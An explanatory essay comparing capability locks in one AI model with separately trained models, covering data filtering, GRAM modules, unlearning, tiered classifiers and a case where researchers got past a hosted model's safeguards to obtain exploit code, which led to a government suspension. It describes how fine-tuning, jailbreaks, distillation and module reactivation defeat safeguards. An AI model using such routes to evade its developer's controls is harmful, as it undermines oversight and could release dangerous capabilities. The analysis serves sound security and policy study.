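# Shipping one AI model with capabilities locked, or separate models: the security comparison

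## One locked model or several models

AI developers often want to give different users different capabilities, because an ability that helps a few specialists can be dangerous once everybody has it. A developer can either keep separate models and give most users one that lacks the sensitive ability, or build one model with every ability and lock the sensitive ones for most users. The choice affects how easily the ability leaks, how many people the developer has to trust, and how much damage a theft would do.

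Suppose a developer wants everyone to have a coding assistant, but only vetted laboratories to have advanced virology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which only a biosecurity laboratory gets virology and general performance stays the same for everyone. The wording of a request is a poor guide to who should get an answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need to know, but someone with worse intentions could ask in the same words.

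The developer can train two separate models, one without the virology literature for the public and one with it for the laboratories. Or it can train one model on everything and add a capability lock, which is any mechanism that stops some users from using an ability the model has. The AI company Anthropic took the second approach in June 2026, when it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small vetted group.

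### Weights, and what people can do with them

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections whose strengths are called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the network processes examples while an algorithm measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned about programming, virology and everything else in the data. Normally, knowledge of one subject is spread across the same weights as knowledge of the others, so an engineer cannot remove the virology by deleting part of the file.

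Training on this scale takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file or set of files that people copy, store or ship as "the model". Copying it costs almost nothing by comparison, and the copy works as well as the original.

Running a model, or inference, means passing an input through its weights to compute an output, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of X-ray images. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in a 2024 report that customising a model this way typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one. Developers use fine-tuning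 to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who can fine-tune the model can train it to comply with those requests instead.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anyone who can send the model a message can attempt one, whereas fine-tuning requires the weights or a service through which the developer lets customers adjust the model. A jailbreak can only bring out what the weights already support, so it matters a great deal whether a restricted ability is in the weights at all.

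### Never learned, cut out, or held back

A developer can restrict an ability, such as virology, in a copy of a model in three ways. It can keep the relevant texts out of the training data, so that the model never learns the ability. It can train the model so that the ability settles in a separable part of the network, then remove that part from the copy. GRAM, the method that Roland and colleagues propose, works this way. Or it can leave the ability in the copy and withhold it from users.

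Developers can hold back an ability in several ways. An external gate is a lock outside the weights, such as a filter or an account check on the developer's servers. A behavioural lock is trained into the model's responses, such as refusing unless the user gives a password. A structural lock depends on how the weights are arranged or which of them are present. For example, if the developer deletes the part of the model that handles virology before handing over a copy, the ability is gone from that copy but remains in the developer's master copy. If that part stays in the file behind a switch, the ability is only held back, even though users see the same behaviour in both cases.

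Someone with a full copy of a model can unlock a capability using the copy alone only if the capability is already in the weights. A locked capability is held back by a filter, a trained refusal or a switch, and an attacker can tamper with any of these. Tampering with a lock on virology capabilities, for example, requires no knowledge of virology. If the weights lack the capability, rewording prompts or changing settings won't supply it. The attacker would need suitable texts, the expertise to choose them, and enough computing power to train the model on them.

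Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, have tried to put this difference on a mathematical footing. They distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability already latent in the model from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, and they propose a way to count how much information the training adds. Imagine sending someone the answers in a training set one by one, using the model's current predictions as the code, and updating the model after each answer. An answer that the model expected takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. The measure is then:

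excess description length = bits needed to send all *n* answers during training − *n* × average bits per new answer after training

If 1,000 answers took 3,000 bits to send, and the finished model would need one bit for each new answer, then fine-tuning has written about 2,000 bits of usable structure into the weights. Surfacing a latent ability may take little data and computing power, whereas teaching a new one takes more, and the amount is more predictable. The paper is theoretical and works with toy models, so it doesn't estimate how much data or computing power it would take to unlock virology in a commercial system. It also warns anyone judging a developer's claims that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical from behaviour. A model that fails every virology question may lack the knowledge or may have learned to suppress it.

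Researchers test whether an ability is absent or only held back by trying to restore it. Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters (roughly, weights) on general text and four restricted fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Then, as an attacker might, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, or pieces of words, from a field it was supposed to lack. Models that had never been trained on the field resisted well, as did models from which the researchers had deleted the part corresponding to it. They also tested an "unlearning" method, which alters a finished model to make it do badly on a chosen subject. Fine-tuning reversed most of the loss in performance, so this kind of unlearning holds an ability back rather than removing it.

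The experiment used half a million tokens to represent an adversary of modest means. Roland and colleagues expect that an adversary with much more data or computing power would partly recover the ability, even in a model that never learned it. Leaving an ability out of a copy therefore does not guarantee that nobody can teach it later.

The evidence on behavioural locks is less favourable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply reversed the safety training of models whose weights they held. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise finds that current training methods meant to make a model resist such tampering are still easy to undo.

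### Who holds the copy

How much security a lock adds also depends on where the weights are. Users of a hosted model send requests to a server and never hold the weights. The developer can check each account, filter requests and answers, keep logs, fix a fault for everyone at once, and cut off a customer. With a distributed model, a user or a partner holds a copy of the weights.

The extreme case of distribution is the open-weight model, which anyone may download. According to NTIA, other people can then adapt the model beyond what its developer intended and run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer control or monitor its use. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall weights after release, because copies still work even if a website takes the file down. An external gate offers almost no protection here, since whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. If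 our developer published its coding assistant with the virology locked but not removed, it would in effect have published the virology. The release would be much easier to defend if the developer had deleted the virology first or never trained the model on it.

Hosting a model does not fully secure it either. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a service, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews an experiment in which researchers used this kind of access to strip protections from a closed model. Customers can also collect a hosted model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. This technique, known as distillation, copies some of the hosted model's capabilities without access to its weights.

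Many commercial arrangements fall between hosting a model and distributing it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers send requests to models that sit in dedicated accounts inside Amazon's cloud. The companies that made the models cannot enter those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The customer therefore uses a hosted model, but its developer has distributed it to one large partner. Google goes further by letting customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres, including on Google-supplied hardware with no outside connection, as Sambi (2026), the vice president in charge of Google Distributed Cloud, announced in April 2026. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the disconnected version, the trade publication DataCentreNews UK reported. That will appeal to customers who fear losing service in a political dispute,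 but it also means that Google has given up one of the main advantages of hosting, even though the weights are not public.

### Why developers want a single artifact

The safest public model may be one that never learned virology, which is a reason to train separate models. Roland and colleagues call separate models the "gold standard", but they look for a substitute because they consider training and deploying several frontier models prohibitively expensive.

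Training separate models quickly becomes more expensive as the number of permissions grows. If a developer wants to grant or withhold access to four fields independently, covering every combination would take 2⁴ = 16 training runs. Ten fields would take 1,024. A single model with a working lock for each field covers every combination. The virology example needs only two models, though, and the developer could train a common base and split it late, so training cost is a much weaker argument for locks there than for a company with dozens of classes of customer.

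Serving the models costs money too, because each one occupies its own chips. This is wasteful if a handful of laboratories use the virology model a few times a day. The developer must also test and correct each model separately whenever it changes something. Wybitul grants that separate models are strongly robust, since they do not contain the unauthorised knowledge, but judges it impractical to train and maintain possibly dozens of variants.

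A single locked model also allows finer control over permissions. Developers already sort customers into access tiers, often after vetting, and everyone in a tier gets the same capabilities. If each tier gets a separate model, a user gets either everything or a model that is weaker across the board, as Roland and colleagues put it in a summary of their work. In Wybitul's sketch of finer permissions for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He estimates that even a cruder version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Finer permissions also fit an old rule of computer security called least privilege, under which each user gets only the access their task requires.

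Least privilege aside, these are reasons of cost and convenience, and they hold whether or not the lock is any good.

### Three questions for any arrangement

Anyone choosing or assessing an arrangement can ask the same questions about each one. Can an unauthorised user reach the capability? How many people could open the lock or copy the weights? What would a thief end up with?

The question about users concerns leakage, which is when people gain use of a locked ability without authorisation. This can happen through a jailbreak or fine-tuning, but also when a laboratory employee lends a colleague a login that gives access to virology capabilities. Separate models don't protect against shared logins.

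An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the weights, the lock or its keys, including contractors and vetted customers. If one model has both virology and coding capabilities, the engineers who keep the coding assistant running may well have access to weights that include virology. A separate virology model could have a smaller staff, provided the developer keeps the two models apart. If a partner hosts a copy, its employees count as insiders too.

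Weight theft, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, takes the model out of its owner's control and leaves the account checks and filters behind on the servers. A thief who copies the single locked model gets both the coding assistant and the virology capability, protected only by whatever locks are built into the weights. If the developer ships separate models, a thief who copies the public one gets a coding assistant and would still have to teach it virology. But a thief who wants virology will go after the laboratories' model instead, so separation helps here only if the developer guards that model better. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Without confirmed cases to study, the comparison has to rest mostly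 on what each copy contains for now.

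## Making separate models for different users

The most direct way to make a model that lacks virology knowledge is to remove virology from its training data and train it from scratch. Developers call this data filtering. A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so software has to sort them. A filter that removes too much will also remove useful biology.

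### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter that can screen an entire training set with less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. A text search then approved the documents that contained fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the collection. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could filter the rest.

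The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on all the text and some on filtered text. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged, which removed about 8% of the documents, including many harmless ones. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test of dual-use biology that kept them from comparing the possible answers with each other. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the biology test covers only factual knowledge, and its questions are fairly harmless stand-ins for what an attacker would want to know.

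Removing whole documents is rather crude, since a web page about growing vegetables may contain a single sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping biology intact. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced each one with a blank that the model never had to predict. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to about a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. Both effects grew with model size. Token filtering also made the models slightly worse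 at biology.

People will still ask a public model virology questions even if it never learned virology. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered medical questions with nonsense, some of it fluent enough to mislead, so a developer would also want to train such a model to refuse these questions. Refusal training worked well on the token-filtered model, which refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training. It worked poorly on the document-filtered model, which refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

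Filtering also works better on some abilities than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that filtering works best when a developer removes an entire scientific or engineering field, and much less well against general tendencies such as toxic language. It also cites a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate skills as intertwined as attacking and defending computer systems. Virology is therefore a more promising candidate for a separate model than hacking.

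### How well the gap survives fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training tend to fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo a safeguard, which matters because customers often adapt models to their own data. When the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on dual-use biology did not change. Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

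Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what other safeguards withstand, but running them costs little. The attack used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in chip time, if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier and argue that the text is harder to obtain. They used an existing research collection, whose makers reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests. Assembling truly dangerous material might take considerably more expertise.

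Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Without those proteins, the larger models were clearly worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good on everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79.

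The 3-billion-parameter model needed at least three times as much computing power to catch up as the one with 650 million parameters. The researchers think the amount needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though they are extrapolating from small ones. Their estimate also leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. That is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but filtering protects much less when the missing data is so easy to get.

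Estimates of how much longer filtering lasts than other methods vary widely. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical ability from their models by filtering or unlearning, then fine-tuned the largest ones until they regained it. This took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The document filtering figure is far below the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report over the safeguards they tested. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and rival safeguards, so a developer can't assume either figure applies to its own model.

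A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. This makes filtering less effective for a model with a search tool, although someone with the same tool could have found the passage without the model. It might also be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a database and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users. The public and the vetted laboratories would then share one set of weights that had never been trained on the virology. But finding an answer in a passage is much easier than helping with research, so I would not assume that a database could replace training.

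### Separate files with the same abilities

A developer gets this protection only if the weaker model never learned the restricted material. Two models with separate files and names can still have nearly the same abilities.

OpenAI's models for security specialists are an example. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a vetting programme that the company set up in February 2026. In April, it began offering the most thoroughly vetted customers a separate model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had fine-tuned from GPT-5.4 to refuse less security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model also "enables new capabilities", such as analysing compiled software without its source code. That could mean that GPT-5.4 lacked this skill, or that it had the skill but refused to use it.

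OpenAI was clearer about the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the model is "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that the preview is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and vetted defenders get GPT-5.5 with filters that block less. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems.

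Test results for these models show that a model's willingness to do security work can be a poor guide to its ability. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* gives OpenAI's figures for how often its models complete advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer general model, completed 1.5% with its safeguards on, while the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a permissive version of the newer model. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an open-ended task of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6-Cyber's cyber capability as "High" but short of "Critical". The Next Web pointed out that this rating covers what the model can do, not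 who may use it.

For security purposes, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber are close to being one model with a tighter and a looser behavioural lock. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are similar in this respect. Keeping the permissive model separate still lets OpenAI restrict and monitor its use, but it does not remove the restricted knowledge from the public model. Anyone assessing a claim of "separate models" should check whether the models diverged before or after they were trained on the restricted material.

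### What it costs to train them separately

Filtering takes little computing power, but each set of permissions needs its own complete training run. Roland and colleagues compared five configurations, a general model with no restricted field and four others with one each. Making these by filtering took five training runs and five times the computing power of a single model. For a leading model, that is a lot of extra computing power for abilities that few customers need.

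Branching produces separate models with less computing power. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, copies it, and trains each copy further on one restricted field mixed with some general text. Roland and colleagues produced all five configurations this way with the computing power of a single ordinary run, and the results came close to those of filtering. The base is a separate public model because it was not trained on the restricted fields. The extra training was short because those fields made up only 1% of the training text. Branching could take more computing power for an ability that requires far more data to learn.

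Each branch also needs its own space on the servers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the space needed by freezing the base model and training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each field. A server can then hold one base model and add whichever adapter a customer is allowed to use.

### How GRAM puts an ability in a removable part

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is an attempt to get the same result from a single training run on all the data. Researchers at the company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

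A typical language model is a stack of layers, each containing a block of processing units called an MLP. Before training, Roland and colleagues add a small extra block beside each MLP for every restricted field. In their 800-million-parameter model, each extra block was a tenth as wide as the MLP beside it. The virology blocks from all the layers form the virology module, and the rest of the network is the core.

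Labels on the training text then determine which parts of the network make the predictions and which parts change:

- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. In the 800-million-parameter model it did so with a probability of one half.
- On general text, training always updates the core. Occasionally it also switches on one module at random, so that the core learns to work well whether or not the modules are there.

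Because the core misses many of the virology updates, the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The output of each layer is a simple sum:

layer output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × virology(*x*) + *m*₂ × cybersecurity(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the input to the layer, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. To make a copy without virology, the developer deletes the virology blocks, which has the same effect on the output as setting their *m* to 0.

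The separation is partial because the core learns from some of the virology text. Updating the core on that text more often makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but the model also keeps more virology knowledge after the module is removed.

### Measuring what is left

Roland and colleagues judge each model by how well it predicts text from a given field. They compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and express the result as a compute ratio:

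compute ratio = training steps the baseline needed to predict the field this well ÷ training steps in the baseline's full run

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps. If a copy without the virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 5,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the copy predicts them as well as the finished baseline.

Models improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a baseline halfway through training has already made most of its progress. Much of that progress is in ordinary language, which helps with any text. A ratio of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the knowledge is gone. Looking at individual tokens, the researchers found that deleting a module did most of its damage on a small number of specialised terms, which an average over all tokens can obscure.

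### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and the other 44 trained the core. They compared this GRAM model with five models trained from scratch on filtered stories. With the module for alien encounters on, GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about that topic, the same as the filtered model trained on them. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for the filtered model.

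The ability to predict stories about bygone eras was much harder to withhold. A filtered model that had never read any of these stories still scored 0.90, presumably because it could learn nearly everything it needed from the other topics. Neither filtering nor GRAM can withhold what a model can also learn from the permitted text.

The second experiment used 800 million parameters and four restricted fields. Its data was realistic, with 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each field. Lisp was the specialised programming language. The table gives the compute ratios, averaged over the five configurations. The last column of ratios gives the scores after the fine-tuning attack with half a million tokens per field.

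| Method | General text | Permitted fields | Withheld fields | Withheld fields after fine-tuning | Training cost | Models to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5× | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1× | 1 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1× | 1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1× | 5 |

MaxEnt, the unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text from a withheld field. Before the attack, the MaxEnt model scored lowest on the withheld fields, so a tester who looked only at the models' behaviour would have ranked it first, but fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning.

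GRAM recovered far less than MaxEnt but slightly more than the filtered models. LoRA recovered the least. Its base model had never seen the restricted text, so removing the adapter leaves a model trained only on filtered data. If the labels are accurate and each customer needs only one restricted field, these results give a developer no security reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA. Roland and colleagues caution that LoRA suits small amounts of restricted data and may do less well when there is more to learn.

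The averages also hide large differences between fields. In the configuration that kept only virology, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The researchers had removed Lisp from the general code, but general web pages and code probably still teach a fair amount about computer security. This fits the doubts about whether filtering can isolate hacking knowledge.

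The fine-tuning attack also used about 1/600 as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models, so it can't show whether GRAM would resist a larger attack for as long as filtering does.

### Combining permissions and coping with missing labels

GRAM did better than LoRA when a customer needed several restricted fields at once. With all four modules on, its virology score fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, although training had never used that combination. LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.78 when the researchers added all the adapters together. Combining the modules did lower GRAM's score on general text, from 0.96 to 0.90.

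GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Real training sets contain unlabelled virology. To imitate this, the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned the restricted material in it. For GRAM, they kept every module on when training on unlabelled text. Scores on the withheld fields were then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either alternative. Roland and colleagues think that once the virology module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology.

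This advantage shrank after malicious fine-tuning, when GRAM scored 0.76 and filtering stayed at 0.85. The comparison also somewhat understates how well filtering can work, because a developer with an unreliable classifier can discard more of the doubtful text. Rathi and Radford found that even poor classifiers made effective filters when set to remove more, given enough computing power for training. The missing labels in the GRAM test were random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the same kind of document.

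### Larger models, and what remains untested

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data with model size. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Its score on the withheld fields fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest. After fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 1.09, so the attack had erased the gap completely. The largest scored only 0.45.

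Part of that improvement comes from the design of the test. The attack always used half a million tokens, which is a shrinking fraction of the training data as models grow. The researchers also trained the two largest sizes only once, so chance could have affected those results. Most importantly, the ratios compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the larger models are still better than smaller ones at the abilities they are supposed to lack. A developer worried about what a public model can do for an attacker needs to test that ability directly, because a model with a low compute ratio may still be unsafe.

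The work is preliminary, and as of July 2026 Anthropic had not applied it to its production models. The experiments measured how well models predict text and did not test whether they could help someone carry out a task. The researchers also did not give the models the instruction-following training that developers give commercial assistants, and that training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Roland and colleagues also expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

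### Deleting a module or switching it off

On its own servers, a developer could keep one complete GRAM model and switch the virology module on only for vetted laboratories. This is cheap and convenient, but it is still a capability lock. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's contribution from zero to full strength. The corresponding ability returned to the baseline's level, and general performance did not change. Someone who obtained the complete file and controlled how it ran could therefore restore the virology ability without virology texts or further training.

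GRAM therefore offers the security of separate models only if the developer deletes the module before a copy leaves the developer's control. Roland and colleagues propose doing this for open-weight releases. The developer would still need to guard its complete master copy as carefully as it would a separately trained virology model.

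## Hosting one model behind filters and access tiers

Anthropic locks some capabilities of a hosted model that it sells under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable's safeguards block much of what the model could do in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers.

The restricted abilities are considerable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a known Windows vulnerability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which the company paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease using Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist did better than all three pairs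 with a specialist.

### The path of a request

Suppose the vaccine researcher from the earlier example asks Fable which features of a viral surface protein human antibodies recognise. The researcher's account determines which safeguards apply, and an ordinary account gets all of them. Separate AI systems called classifiers then check the exchange for potential misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and work on building rival frontier models.

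Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes how this check works in two stages for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reviews the flagged traffic, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation. This lets Anthropic screen everything without running a second language model on every message. Anthropic trained the second stage on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated, with extra weight on long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

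When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic's apps send it to a model from the company's less capable Opus line and notify the user of the switch. Developers using Fable through the API instead get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let Opus answer. The substitute at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. By August 2026, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, so the vaccine researcher would still get an answer, though from a model with less knowledge of biology.

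Although the probe reads the inside of the model, it is still an external gate, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past traffic for patterns of misuse that no single message would reveal. For these searches, it required customers to let it keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even when they used the models through another company's cloud. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it.

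### Lifting one lock and keeping another

Because each classifier covers its own subject, Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one subject and keep the rest. It announced these arrangements when it launched the models on June 9, 2026:

| Customers | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General public | On | On |
| Project Glasswing partners | Lifted | On |
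| Selected biology researchers (planned) | On | Lifted |

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give an earlier Mythos model to organisations that defend important software. Under the biology programme, the full model would answer the vaccine researcher, but a request from the same account for help with hacking would still go to Opus. Anthropic described the biology programme both as Fable 5 without the biology safeguards and as access to Mythos 5. Both descriptions are accurate because the names refer to settings of the same model.

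A developer using separate models would have needed one for each row of the table, while Anthropic only had to change which filters ran for which accounts. This is close to the finer control over permissions that Wybitul wanted, although the categories are still broad.

Anthropic later added a more limited form of access through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all Claude Enterprise customers. These customers get the model's findings but cannot write its prompts, as the software blogger paddo pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026).

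### The evidence at launch

Anthropic reported that requests fell back to Opus in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. This figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks, so it does not measure how accurate the filters are. It is also an average over all users, including those whose work has nothing to do with computers or biology. The rate was higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests a model on technical work through a computer's command line. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on that test fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Programmers can expect to trigger the filters much more often than the average user.

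The evidence on the strength of the safeguards mostly concerned universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour at once. Anthropic's bug bounty, which offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief initial testing. Another outside tester sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly worded and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none of them.

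The Institute's progress suggests that the testers' skill matters more than the number of hours they spend. Single requests and public techniques are also a fairly easy test, since a determined attacker can hold a long conversation and try something new. Anthropic thought that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make finding them take enough time and effort that it could stop them before anyone used them widely. That is a sensible aim for a hosted model, because its developer can watch for attacks and respond.

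### The suspension of both models

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

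CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Its access tiers sorted customers by whether it had vetted them for sensitive work, which did not help it apply a rule about nationality.

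Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On June 26 the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1 with a new classifier.

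### Two views of a narrow bypass

The government cited national security, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the specific concern, and officials had described the bypass only verbally. Much of what is known about the government's reasoning therefore comes from Anthropic, the company it was restricting.

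The public facts still support a case for caution. Anthropic had told customers that Fable without safeguards could be used to cause serious damage, and researchers had now got past some of those safeguards. Officials could not be sure that a narrow bypass would stay narrow, particularly as the AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal one. They could also reverse a suspension, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

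Anthropic considered the order out of proportion to the finding. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. In its view, the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that Fable's filters blocked as a precaution. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

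The disagreement is over whether to judge a bypass by what it has produced or by what it might lead to. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about how much further a skilled attacker could have taken their method. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's position, though the report of CAISI's view is secondhand.

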